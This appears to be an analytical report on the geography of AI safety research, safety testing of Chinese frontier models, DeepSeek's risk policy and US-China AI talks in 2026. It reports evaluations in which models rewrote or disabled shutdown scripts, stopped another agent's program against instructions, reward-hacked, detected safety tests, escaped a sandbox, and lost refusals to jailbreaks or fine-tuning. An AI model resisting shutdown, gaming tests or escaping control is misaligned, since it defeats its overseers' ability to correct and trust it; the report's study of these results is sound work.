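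Singapore, with a population of about six million, has 165 top-cited articles, compared with India's 100. It is not among ETO's ten leading countries by total output, so it must have fewer articles than Japan's 931. At least 17% of Singapore's articles are therefore top-cited, compared with 14% of American articles. Almost half of the 165 have an author at Nanyang Technological University, so the result depends heavily on one institution.

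Some of Singapore's success probably comes from work with foreign partners, since a paper by nine researchers in Beijing and one in Singapore counts fully for both places. Even so, the city has more well-cited researchers to hire from than you would expect from its population, which may give foreign safety groups a reason to open offices there.

### Africa and Latin America

Government membership of international bodies is a misleading sign of safety work in these regions. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and CEPA lists Brazil among the countries that have created an institute since. Neither fact shows that a government employs safety researchers, as veda.ng points out in Kenya's case.

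McAleese's list has no organisation that is clearly based in Africa or Latin America, partly because McAleese's search could easily miss small training programmes. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town have both trained people in the field. It is unclear how many paid researchers either of them, or Brazil's institute, had in late 2026. The two regions probably have tens of full-time safety jobs at most, which would barely change any of the worldwide shares.

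### Do local researchers stay?

Training is spreading faster than jobs. The Tokyo engineer teaches a technical safety course to more than 20 students in the city and has begun teaching in Taipei and Hong Kong. Students who finish such a course and want to do research full-time have few employers nearby. Their next step may well be a fellowship such as MATS, which would usually mean moving to Berkeley or London.

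Direct evidence on where graduates go is scarce, and MATS does not break down its alumni figures by nationality. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* is the best testimony from Asia. It describes researchers leaving for better salaries in the United States and argues that no middle-sized Asian country can match American or Chinese pay. It also argues that a clear research career matters as much as money, and that Japan does not offer one. This is plausible, but it is based on conversations and reasoning about incentives, with no count of who left.

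Canada has made keeping researchers an explicit aim. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists retaining highly qualified people among the expected results of its safety funding. Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, also called keeping talent in the country a priority when the government announced its new AI strategy. One-year grants are a weak way to do this, because a postdoc whose funding ends after 12 months has to look for another job almost immediately.

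LawZero gives local graduates a stronger reason to stay in Canada. Riehl notes that many of its researchers have connections to Mila, so at least some people who trained in Montreal have found safety work there. If LawZero grows from 40 to 100 staff as planned, it will create three times as many posts as the first ten grants could have supported. It may fill many of them from abroad, which would enlarge the Canadian community but not show that local graduates stay.

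Brussels has a different problem, which is keeping its staff. The citizenship rule means new contract staff come from within the EU, and Brauner's move shows that the AI Office can attract people from British and American institutions. But contract staff must find a permanent post or leave within six years, and by then they will have the experience that frontier companies want.

Even London loses researchers to California. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to CEPA. Smaller centres with lower budgets will probably lose a larger share of their most sought-after researchers, unless more employers follow FAR.AI and LawZero in opening offices where those researchers already live.

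## Who does safety work on frontier models made outside the West?

Chinese developers do nearly all the safety work on their own models before release, sometimes with help from testers in China. Researchers in the United States, Britain and other countries usually start after a model is released. If its weights are open, they can test it thoroughly and study how it works, but they have no say in how the developer trains it or whether the developer releases it. It is hard to tell how much safety work the developers do, because they publish safety results for very few of their models.

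### From training to use

The table follows a typical Chinese frontier model through four stages.

| Stage | Who can do safety work | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and environments | The developer and its suppliers | Inspect whatever the developer publishes |
| Alignment training | The developer | Publish methods that the developer can copy |
| Testing before release | The developer, testers it hires and Chinese state bodies | Very little without an invitation |
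| Monitoring after release | The developer and other companies that host the model | Test the model and report incidents |

A developer first trains a model to predict huge amounts of text, then has it practise tasks in simulated environments. Mistakes in training can teach the model bad habits before anyone tests it. DeepSeek has a public guide to how it trains its models, but readers can't use it to check the data. Outsiders could find the leaks in Xiaomi's training environments only because the company had published those environments.

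The audits that CMLKevin and Sun propose would bring outsiders into the companies at this first stage. They say they are on good terms with several developers and that some have shown direct interest. They also want to help draft Chinese and international standards for safety during training.

Alignment training depends even more on the developer's own staff, and a typical company may have only five to ten people doing it. They show the model examples of good answers and reward the behaviour they want. An outsider can publish a better method, but somebody at the company has to read it, adapt it and find the computing power to use it.

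Before release, the developer decides who tests the model. American companies let Britain's AISI test some of their models then, but no Chinese developer appears to have a similar agreement with a Western institute. The Chinese government can also influence the release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi Jinping called for both open source and stronger control in the same speech in July, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI judged in its newsletter that they would not end open-weight releases.

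When people use a model through the developer's own app, the developer can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on someone else's computer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm never contacts the developer's servers, so the developer would have nothing to monitor. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites the worm as a reason for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents.

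Chinese companies have a legal duty to report incidents. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote in December 2025 that this duty and the rules on labelling AI content gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But the reports go to the Chinese authorities, and researchers abroad may never see them.

### What a downloaded copy gives a researcher

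A researcher in London or Nairobi who downloads an open-weight model can run the same test thousands of times, look inside the network while it runs, and retrain it to see how easily its behaviour changes. The developer cannot withdraw access or veto the results. Most outsiders have less access to Claude or GPT, which they can use only through a service the developer controls.

The downloaded copy can also be less safe than the one on the developer's website. A hosted model is trained to refuse some requests, and filters on the server check both requests and answers. The downloaded weights include the refusal training but not the filters, and a user can remove the refusals with further training.

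Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, run with and without guardrails, with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the August version could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

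The testers also attacked the model with jailbreaks that they adapted as they went. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised its safety scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. With them on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study. Someone who downloads the weights gets this benefit only if they build their own filters.

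Modified copies make the problem worse because testing the original reveals little about them. A company might accidentally weaken a model's refusals while retraining it to answer customers' questions, and a criminal could remove them deliberately. Anyone who relies on a modified copy would have to test that copy separately.

Openness also has safety benefits. DeepSeek argues that defenders can run open models on their own machines and that outside programmers can build safety tools for those models. Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, says that more and more people in the American AI industry think China's open models are better for safety than closed ones. Companies that build products on cheap open models have a commercial reason to say so, but they are right that outsiders can inspect these models.

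Outside researchers may get less access as the models become more capable. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax has restricted some abilities in the public version of M4, its new flagship model, and will offer them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. MiniMax said that in its own tests M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attacked the company's own systems. Keeping such abilities from the public is sensible, but it also prevents foreign researchers from studying the abilities that most need checking.

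### How rarely Chinese developers publish results

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm that reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had a result at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

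The 3.6% figure understates how much the companies disclose about their most important models. The 857 releases average about 95 per company in less than six years, so most cannot have been frontier models. Many were probably small or specialised versions that pose little risk. If each company had released ten flagship models, and all 31 results were for those, about a third of the flagships would have had a published result. Even then, at most one in ten would have had one by launch, when users and outside researchers need it most.

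The count also misses private tests. DIGITIMES relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing its scope or timing. It also quoted the head of a Singapore non-profit, who said that American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money. Chinese companies have reasons to stay quiet. Experts told the outlet that the authorities watch closely for threats from AI and that bad results could damage confidence in a product. In China, a low rate of publication is therefore weaker evidence that companies aren't testing than it would be in the United States. But private tests do little to reassure outsiders, who cannot check them.

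Nobody seems to have made the same count for Western developers. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish risk assessments, so their rate for flagship models must be far higher. Other American companies have done less. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish required safety information for Grok 4.5. If a count of Western releases included every small model, as the Chinese count appears to, the rate would probably be well below 100%. The gap between Chinese and Western developers is real, but its size is unknown.

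### Chinese testers

Concordia AI runs the most regular programme of public tests in China. The first edition of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to the post *10 key insights*. The platform gives each model a Risk Index for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In that edition, all four indices had risen sharply over the previous year.

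In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be true if the models' dangerous abilities grew faster than their safeguards improved. Some of the August rise could also come from a change in method, because Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July.

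Concordia AI has a more complicated interest in its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for them. They agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings. The 40% figure is unflattering, which suggests that Concordia AI was free to publish unfavorable results. But a tester that depends on such work still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. DeepSeek's new safety policy also draws on a framework that Concordia AI helped to write.

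The 40% figure is also less reliable because DeepSeek V4 Pro often identified that it was being tested, especially in two well-known tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. A model that treats a situation as fictional might behave better than usual, or it might act out the story and behave worse. Concordia AI therefore advises caution about those results.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, got a similar result with another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The group ran 34 evaluations on it (Reuters, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). When warned of an upcoming shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not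 to interfere.

The drop to 2% suggests that one clear sentence in the instructions can prevent most of this behaviour, but whoever runs the model has to know to write it. Fangcun AI said V4.1 Flash was, in the week after its release, the most-used model on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models. With that much use, even an uncommon failure could happen many times a day.

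The state's own tests are harder to use. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, assessed two models from DeepSeek, four from Zhipu and nine from Alibaba, mainly for risks in writing code. ChinAI reports that one of the 15 models was in the safest of four grades, three were low-risk, nine were medium-risk and two were high-risk. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, and both high-risk models could have come from any one of the three companies. A company choosing a coding model therefore wouldn't learn which ones to avoid.

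Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit companies, which take part by choice. CAICT also belongs to a ministry that both promotes and regulates the AI industry, so it has little reason to embarrass a successful Chinese developer. It has still reported bad results in general terms. For example, it reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200% more harmful content under attack.

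Another centre under the same ministry began building a second benchmark (a standard set of tests) in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six subjects: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 specific risks, including jailbreaks and data leaks, but none of the six subjects is explicitly about hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. The centre has invited companies to help build the benchmark, which should make the tests more practical but gives developers a say in how the state will judge them.

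### Foreign testers and conflicting results

CAISI is the best-resourced American tester of Chinese models. As a government body, it has an interest in the contest with China, and its reports compare the two countries' models directly. But it has also reported results that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2 matching an American model only six months old. It assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI, which makes a purely American bias less likely. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which suits a safety test because a criminal with a downloaded copy would use the model the same way.

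In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit-building tasks. It would have looked much safer in a test made up only of openly malicious requests than in one made up of those tasks.

Differences in the tests probably explain most of the apparent contradictions between testers. Holistic AI, which sells AI testing and governance services, gave some Chinese models excellent marks in late 2025. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax M2 resisted 100% of the company's jailbreaks, the same as Claude 4.5, while DeepSeek resisted 87% and Kimi K2 only 42%. The Chinese models differed from one another far more than the best Chinese and American models did, so "Chinese models" is too broad a category for judging safety.

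Open models did worse in a later test of AI agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. This is consistent with the result for MiniMax M2, because a model can refuse a dangerous question and still cause harm in a long task where nobody asks for anything dangerous, as Fangcun AI's tests show. The two results also come from tests that were a year apart and covered different models.

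Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight models in every area, including hacking. In July, AISI had named V4 Pro one of the two leading open-weight models for hacking. Concordia AI's comparison with newer models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, could explain the difference.

All of these testers also have to deal with models that can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, which grew out of Singapore's safety hub, found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional while working through it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Good test results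 from late 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same results a year earlier.

### What the developers have promised

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls it China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open-weight releases. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to approve a model's online service and whether to approve the release of its weights. It will also compare each new model with rival models in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

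| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for opening the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, protective measures, consideration of a phased release and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

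A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says it will not accept. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight rival but weaker than Claude, and unremarkable in the other three areas. The model would be rated L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for the rest. DeepSeek could put it on its website after one approval. Before releasing the weights, it would have to test the model without guardrails, reduce the hacking risk and get the committee's consent.

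The policy addresses the main weakness of open weights, since DeepSeek will test the downloadable version of every model it plans to open. The company has also promised to keep the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, and to explain each decision in the document that accompanies a model.

However, the tiers can miss dangerous behaviour because they measure only ability. Based on Concordia AI's results, the August version of V4 Pro would probably be rated L1 in every area, even though it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of unguarded tests. The ordinary safety tests would have to catch that behaviour. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is inclined to.

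The thresholds for L2 also rise if another company openly releases a more dangerous model first, so DeepSeek can then release a slightly weaker one under the standard procedure. This makes some sense, because criminals would already have the stronger model. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve.

Enforcement depends almost entirely on DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek has set no numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. Liu doubts that AI companies will always keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. American companies have similar problems. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute told Meta to make its thresholds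 measurable and to set up audits of its framework.

Other Chinese developers have taken narrower steps. In September and October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking. A staged release can help if testers find problems before the weights become public. AISI published the results of its hacking tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro only after Moonshot had released the weights. The model did so well that Moonshot's curbs probably make Kimi refuse hacking requests more than they reduce its ability to hack.

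DeepSeek's work on reward hacking seems unfinished, judging by Concordia AI's tests. V4 Pro sometimes looked up answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, although the testers found few exact shortcuts. They tested the August version, so the results don't show whether later models have improved.

The Future of Life Institute described Z.AI as more transparent than other Chinese companies. It also credited Z.AI with some safety research that feeds into its products and some useful arrangements for responding to incidents.

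### Frameworks and state standards

DeepSeek, a leading developer, took the categories of red lines in its release rules from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which two research organisations, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, wrote together and have since updated to version 2.0. Concordia AI's staff probably have little power over any single release, but shaping developers' rules in this way could affect more models than another round of tests would.

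China's main state guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. This is a change of emphasis, since a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control only a medium-to-low priority.

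The guidance does not require developers to do much testing. The Future of Life Institute described China's technical standards on AI risk management as voluntary, unlike the rules on labelling and incident reports. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report promptly to the government. Such reporting depends on developers having enough safety staff to notice problems.

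### Do Western safety methods transfer to Chinese models?

The concentration of researchers in the United States and Britain matters less if safety methods work on any model, because a Chinese developer can read their papers and apply the methods. Chinese and American companies use similar designs and training techniques. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese developers at first built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Chinese and American models also resist shutdown, exploit weak checks and recognise tests in similar ways. A method that fixes one of these problems in Claude therefore has a fair chance of working in Kimi.

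Testing methods have moved from the United States to China. The Agentic-Misalignment test, which Concordia AI ran on V4 Pro, began as an experiment at Anthropic in San Francisco. But descriptions of a public test spread across the internet and into training data, so later models are more likely to recognise it. Chinese testers therefore need a steady supply of new, private tests, which requires skilled staff of their own.

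The results for training methods are encouraging but indirect. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro was substantially safer in August than in April, and MiniMax M2's score against Holistic AI's jailbreaks shows that a Chinese developer can match a leading American one on at least one measure. We can't tell from either result whether the methods came from Western papers, Chinese research or the developers' own work.

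Safeguards that run on a developer's servers transfer much less well. American companies rely heavily on filters, account bans and monitoring, which stop working when anyone can download the model. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes this limit. Making the weights themselves resistant to misuse would help more, but researchers at companies that keep their best models closed have less commercial reason to work on that.

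With so few alignment staff to apply published methods, a Chinese company may have to choose between repairing its training environments, building new tests and adapting methods from elsewhere. Incentives may differ too. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the court's official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users. This could encourage companies to test their agents more thoroughly, though the effect will depend on what judges accept as sufficient care.

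Language may also be an obstacle. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question in Chinese, about the distance between two paths in a tree, could send DeepSeek R1 into reasoning that never ended. A tester working only in English could easily have missed it. But random characters caused the same failure, so the flaw was not purely a matter of language. It is harder to test whether refusals that a model learned mainly in one language hold in another, because testers must be able to write convincing attacks in both.

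Chinese and Western testers also disagree about what counts as harm. In a joint test by CAICT and Ant Group, 6% of R1's reasoning touched on categories they called sensitive, and CAICT treated this as a new kind of content security risk. Such categories can include political subjects that a British tester would not consider dangerous. A Chinese company can copy a Western method for making a model refuse requests and use it to enforce censorship.

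The claim that safety work transfers is therefore strongest for knowledge about how models fail and how to test them, and much weaker for protections that depend on a developer's servers, staff or willingness to delay a release.

### Mistral as a comparison

Mistral is a Western developer by the definition used here, but it shows the scrutiny that an open-weight company outside the United States and China can face. Outsiders can download many of its models, as they can DeepSeek's, but Mistral is based in the European Union, where the European AI Office can more easily use its legal powers.

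The EU's AI Act also covers Chinese models that companies offer in Europe, but it would be much harder to enforce an order against a developer whose staff and computers are in China. European businesses that download the weights may have to test the models themselves, according to ChinaTechNews. The European AI Office has at least begun to involve Chinese testers, choosing Concordia AI in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

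## Does the concentration help or hinder international coordination?

The concentration helps American AI companies agree with one another, but it has done little to help governments cooperate. In 2026, rivalry between the United States and China limited coordination much more than the location of safety researchers did. The concentration matters most for other countries, many of which have too few experts to judge what the United States and China tell them about AI risks.

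### The argument that it helps

The case for concentration has four steps:

1. Most safety experts work in a few places and know one another, so they can settle technical questions quickly.
2. They work in or near the leading companies, so company leaders hear their arguments.
3. The companies can agree on precautions, and two allied governments, the American and the British, can back them.
4. Such an agreement covers much of the frontier, because American companies lead the field.

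People who share offices do exchange results faster, and there is some evidence that concentration also helps rival companies agree. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models. By Monday, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had said they agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Competitors seldom agree in public that fast. It is harder to say how much safety researchers influenced this, because each of the three men also had a commercial interest in what the others did.

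The third step failed. On the Sunday, President Trump played down the calls for his administration to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The United States and Britain didn't act together either. That same month, American companies withheld new models from Britain's AISI for 17 days at the White House's request.

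The fourth step is true only temporarily. Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the gap would close in about that time. It might take somewhat longer, since Chinese developers learn from American models and use American chips. Amodei similarly wrote in the essay that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China.

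### Two arguments that it hinders

One argument is about expertise:

1. Most countries have few people who can test a frontier model or find the errors in a technical report about one.
2. Their governments therefore can't judge whether a claimed danger is real, or check whether another country is keeping an agreement.
3. They stay out of agreements, or sign ones too vague to check.

The other is about reputation:

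1. The best-known people who warn about AI risk run American companies or work near them.
2. Some of them also ask for policies that would keep the United States ahead.
3. Other governments come to see safety as an American industry's position, and reject it.

Countries need expertise to verify agreements on AI. Suppose several countries agree to have outsiders test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, estimate how many chips each one contains, and tell a training run from the ordinary work of answering users, all without seeing the model's weights, which no company would hand over. Britain could supply inspectors, but India's safety institute could not, because it seems to have no permanent staff.

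China, by contrast, has perhaps 100 to 300 technical safety researchers, as well as state testers such as CAICT, which is more than enough to staff a negotiating team. A lack of experts therefore does little to explain the slow talks between Washington and Beijing.

### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no agreement. The current dialogue dates from May 2026, but its first session seems to have taken place only in September. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

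| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The two governments launch a dialogue on AI |
| 20 September | Economic officials meeting in New York discuss a channel for AI concerns |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 8 October | China's foreign ministry gives no date for the next session |
| 10 November | The US secretary of state says there is nothing to announce |
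| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Economic officials led the AI dialogue, with Vice-premier He Lifeng representing China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the United States, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the two delegations discussed the channel on the Sunday before Xi's state visit to Washington.

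At the end of the visit, each government published its own account of the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November. The Chinese government called it the China-US AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both names describe a dialogue about AI. However, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), while the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

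The November session probably did not take place. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on 10 November that the two sides had heard each other's views in technical-level conversations, and called the matter "a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Two weeks later, and five days after the leaders had met, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one since. They may count the technical conversations or the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange, which would fit the White House's looser wording, "by November", more easily than China's.

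The incident channel is the most practical part of the deal, but it too is unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Whether the channel works depends on these details. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and copies itself to rented servers abroad. Somebody at the company has to notice and decide that this is serious enough to report, and a ministry in Beijing has to pass the report on. Officials in Washington then have to work out from the message how dangerous the agent is and whom to warn. Noticing the escape and deciding to report it depend on the developer's safety staff, who may number only five to ten. If the servers are in Malaysia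 or Kenya, nobody has a duty under the channel to tell the government there.

Chinese negotiators seem to know about the gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that time had been short in September and that the two sides meant to deal with specifics in November. It listed three subjects. The first was a common scale of risks, since the two sides can hardly coordinate if they define "major risk" differently. The second was which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what to do if a country fails to report. The third was a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. Technical experts could do most of the work on the first two.

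Bessent's aims overlapped with this list. In a speech on 10 November, he said that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen was about military AI. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human. The second promise is much weaker because it would allow an autonomous system to carry out a small strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained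 how the pledge will work. The pledge covers more than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which was only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement was clearer.

### "Fearmongering", and what Chinese readers see

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He may have been rejecting the idea that advanced AI is dangerous, or responding to what the essay said about China. Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres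 abroad.

News agencies presented Guo's remark differently. Castillo and Chan, writing for the Associated Press, described it as an answer to a call to curb China's AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state agency, described it as an answer to company leaders who wanted to slow the technology down, and did not mention the chips. Readers of Xinhua's English report would conclude that Beijing opposes a slowdown, whereas AP readers would conclude that it opposes being held back, as almost any government would.

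The second reading fits better with what other Chinese officials said. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

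Chinese technology media treat Western safety arguments quite differently from the way the foreign ministry does. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four long Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays each got more than 20 Chinese write-ups and probably over a million readers: Amodei's earlier essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) and "AI 2027", a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, threads about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views.

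Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essays. AI Frontiers calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic, which may be slightly overstated, because a neutral summary shows interest and not agreement. The study also had no comparison group, such as coverage of a new phone or of a Chinese essay on the same subject. But ridicule and hostility would have been easy to find if they had been common.

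Only 43% of the write-ups mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. One financial news site published a nearly complete translation of his essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes most of these cuts to writers and editors acting without orders from the state.

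In January, Chinese readers got Amodei's argument about safety without the geopolitics, and received it well. In September, the foreign ministry was asked about an Amodei essay that included the geopolitics, and called it fearmongering. These are only two cases, and a ministry will always be quicker to take offence than a technology blog, but they suggest that the demand for chip controls did more damage than the claim that AI is dangerous.

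The study supports this with another case. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites stressed Sanders's worries and his proposal for a treaty. An American safety advocate can evidently get a fair hearing in China. The reputation argument is therefore right about the policies that favour the United States, but weaker on where the advocates work.

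However, AI Frontiers published the study in May, when the four essays were freely available in China and the state had no single position on them. The September dispute may have made editors more careful.

### What geography explains and what rivalry explains

The concentration of researchers and the rivalry between the United States and China hinder coordination separately. If half of San Francisco's safety researchers moved to Beijing, Delhi and São Paulo, the United States would still restrict chip exports and Trump would still want to win. If the rivalry ended but the researchers stayed where they are, the two governments could staff a working incident channel with people they already have, though smaller countries would still be short of experts.

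| What happened in 2026 | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company heads backed a slowdown within two days | Geography | The companies are close together and draw on the same small field |
| Trump declined to slow AI down | Rivalry | Trump's stated reason was the race with China |
| Beijing spoke of fearmongering | Mostly rivalry | The essay asked for chip controls, though it helped that its writer runs an American company |
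| Economic officials led the AI talks | Rivalry | The two governments treated AI as part of a trade dispute |
| The incident channel had no public rules | Unclear | Distrust, slow diplomacy or too few technical staff could each explain it |
| AISI lost access to new models for 17 days | Geography | The companies are American, so Washington could ask them |

The geographic pattern in the last row reflects where the companies are. British safety staff could not change it, although Britain has more of them for its size than any other large country.

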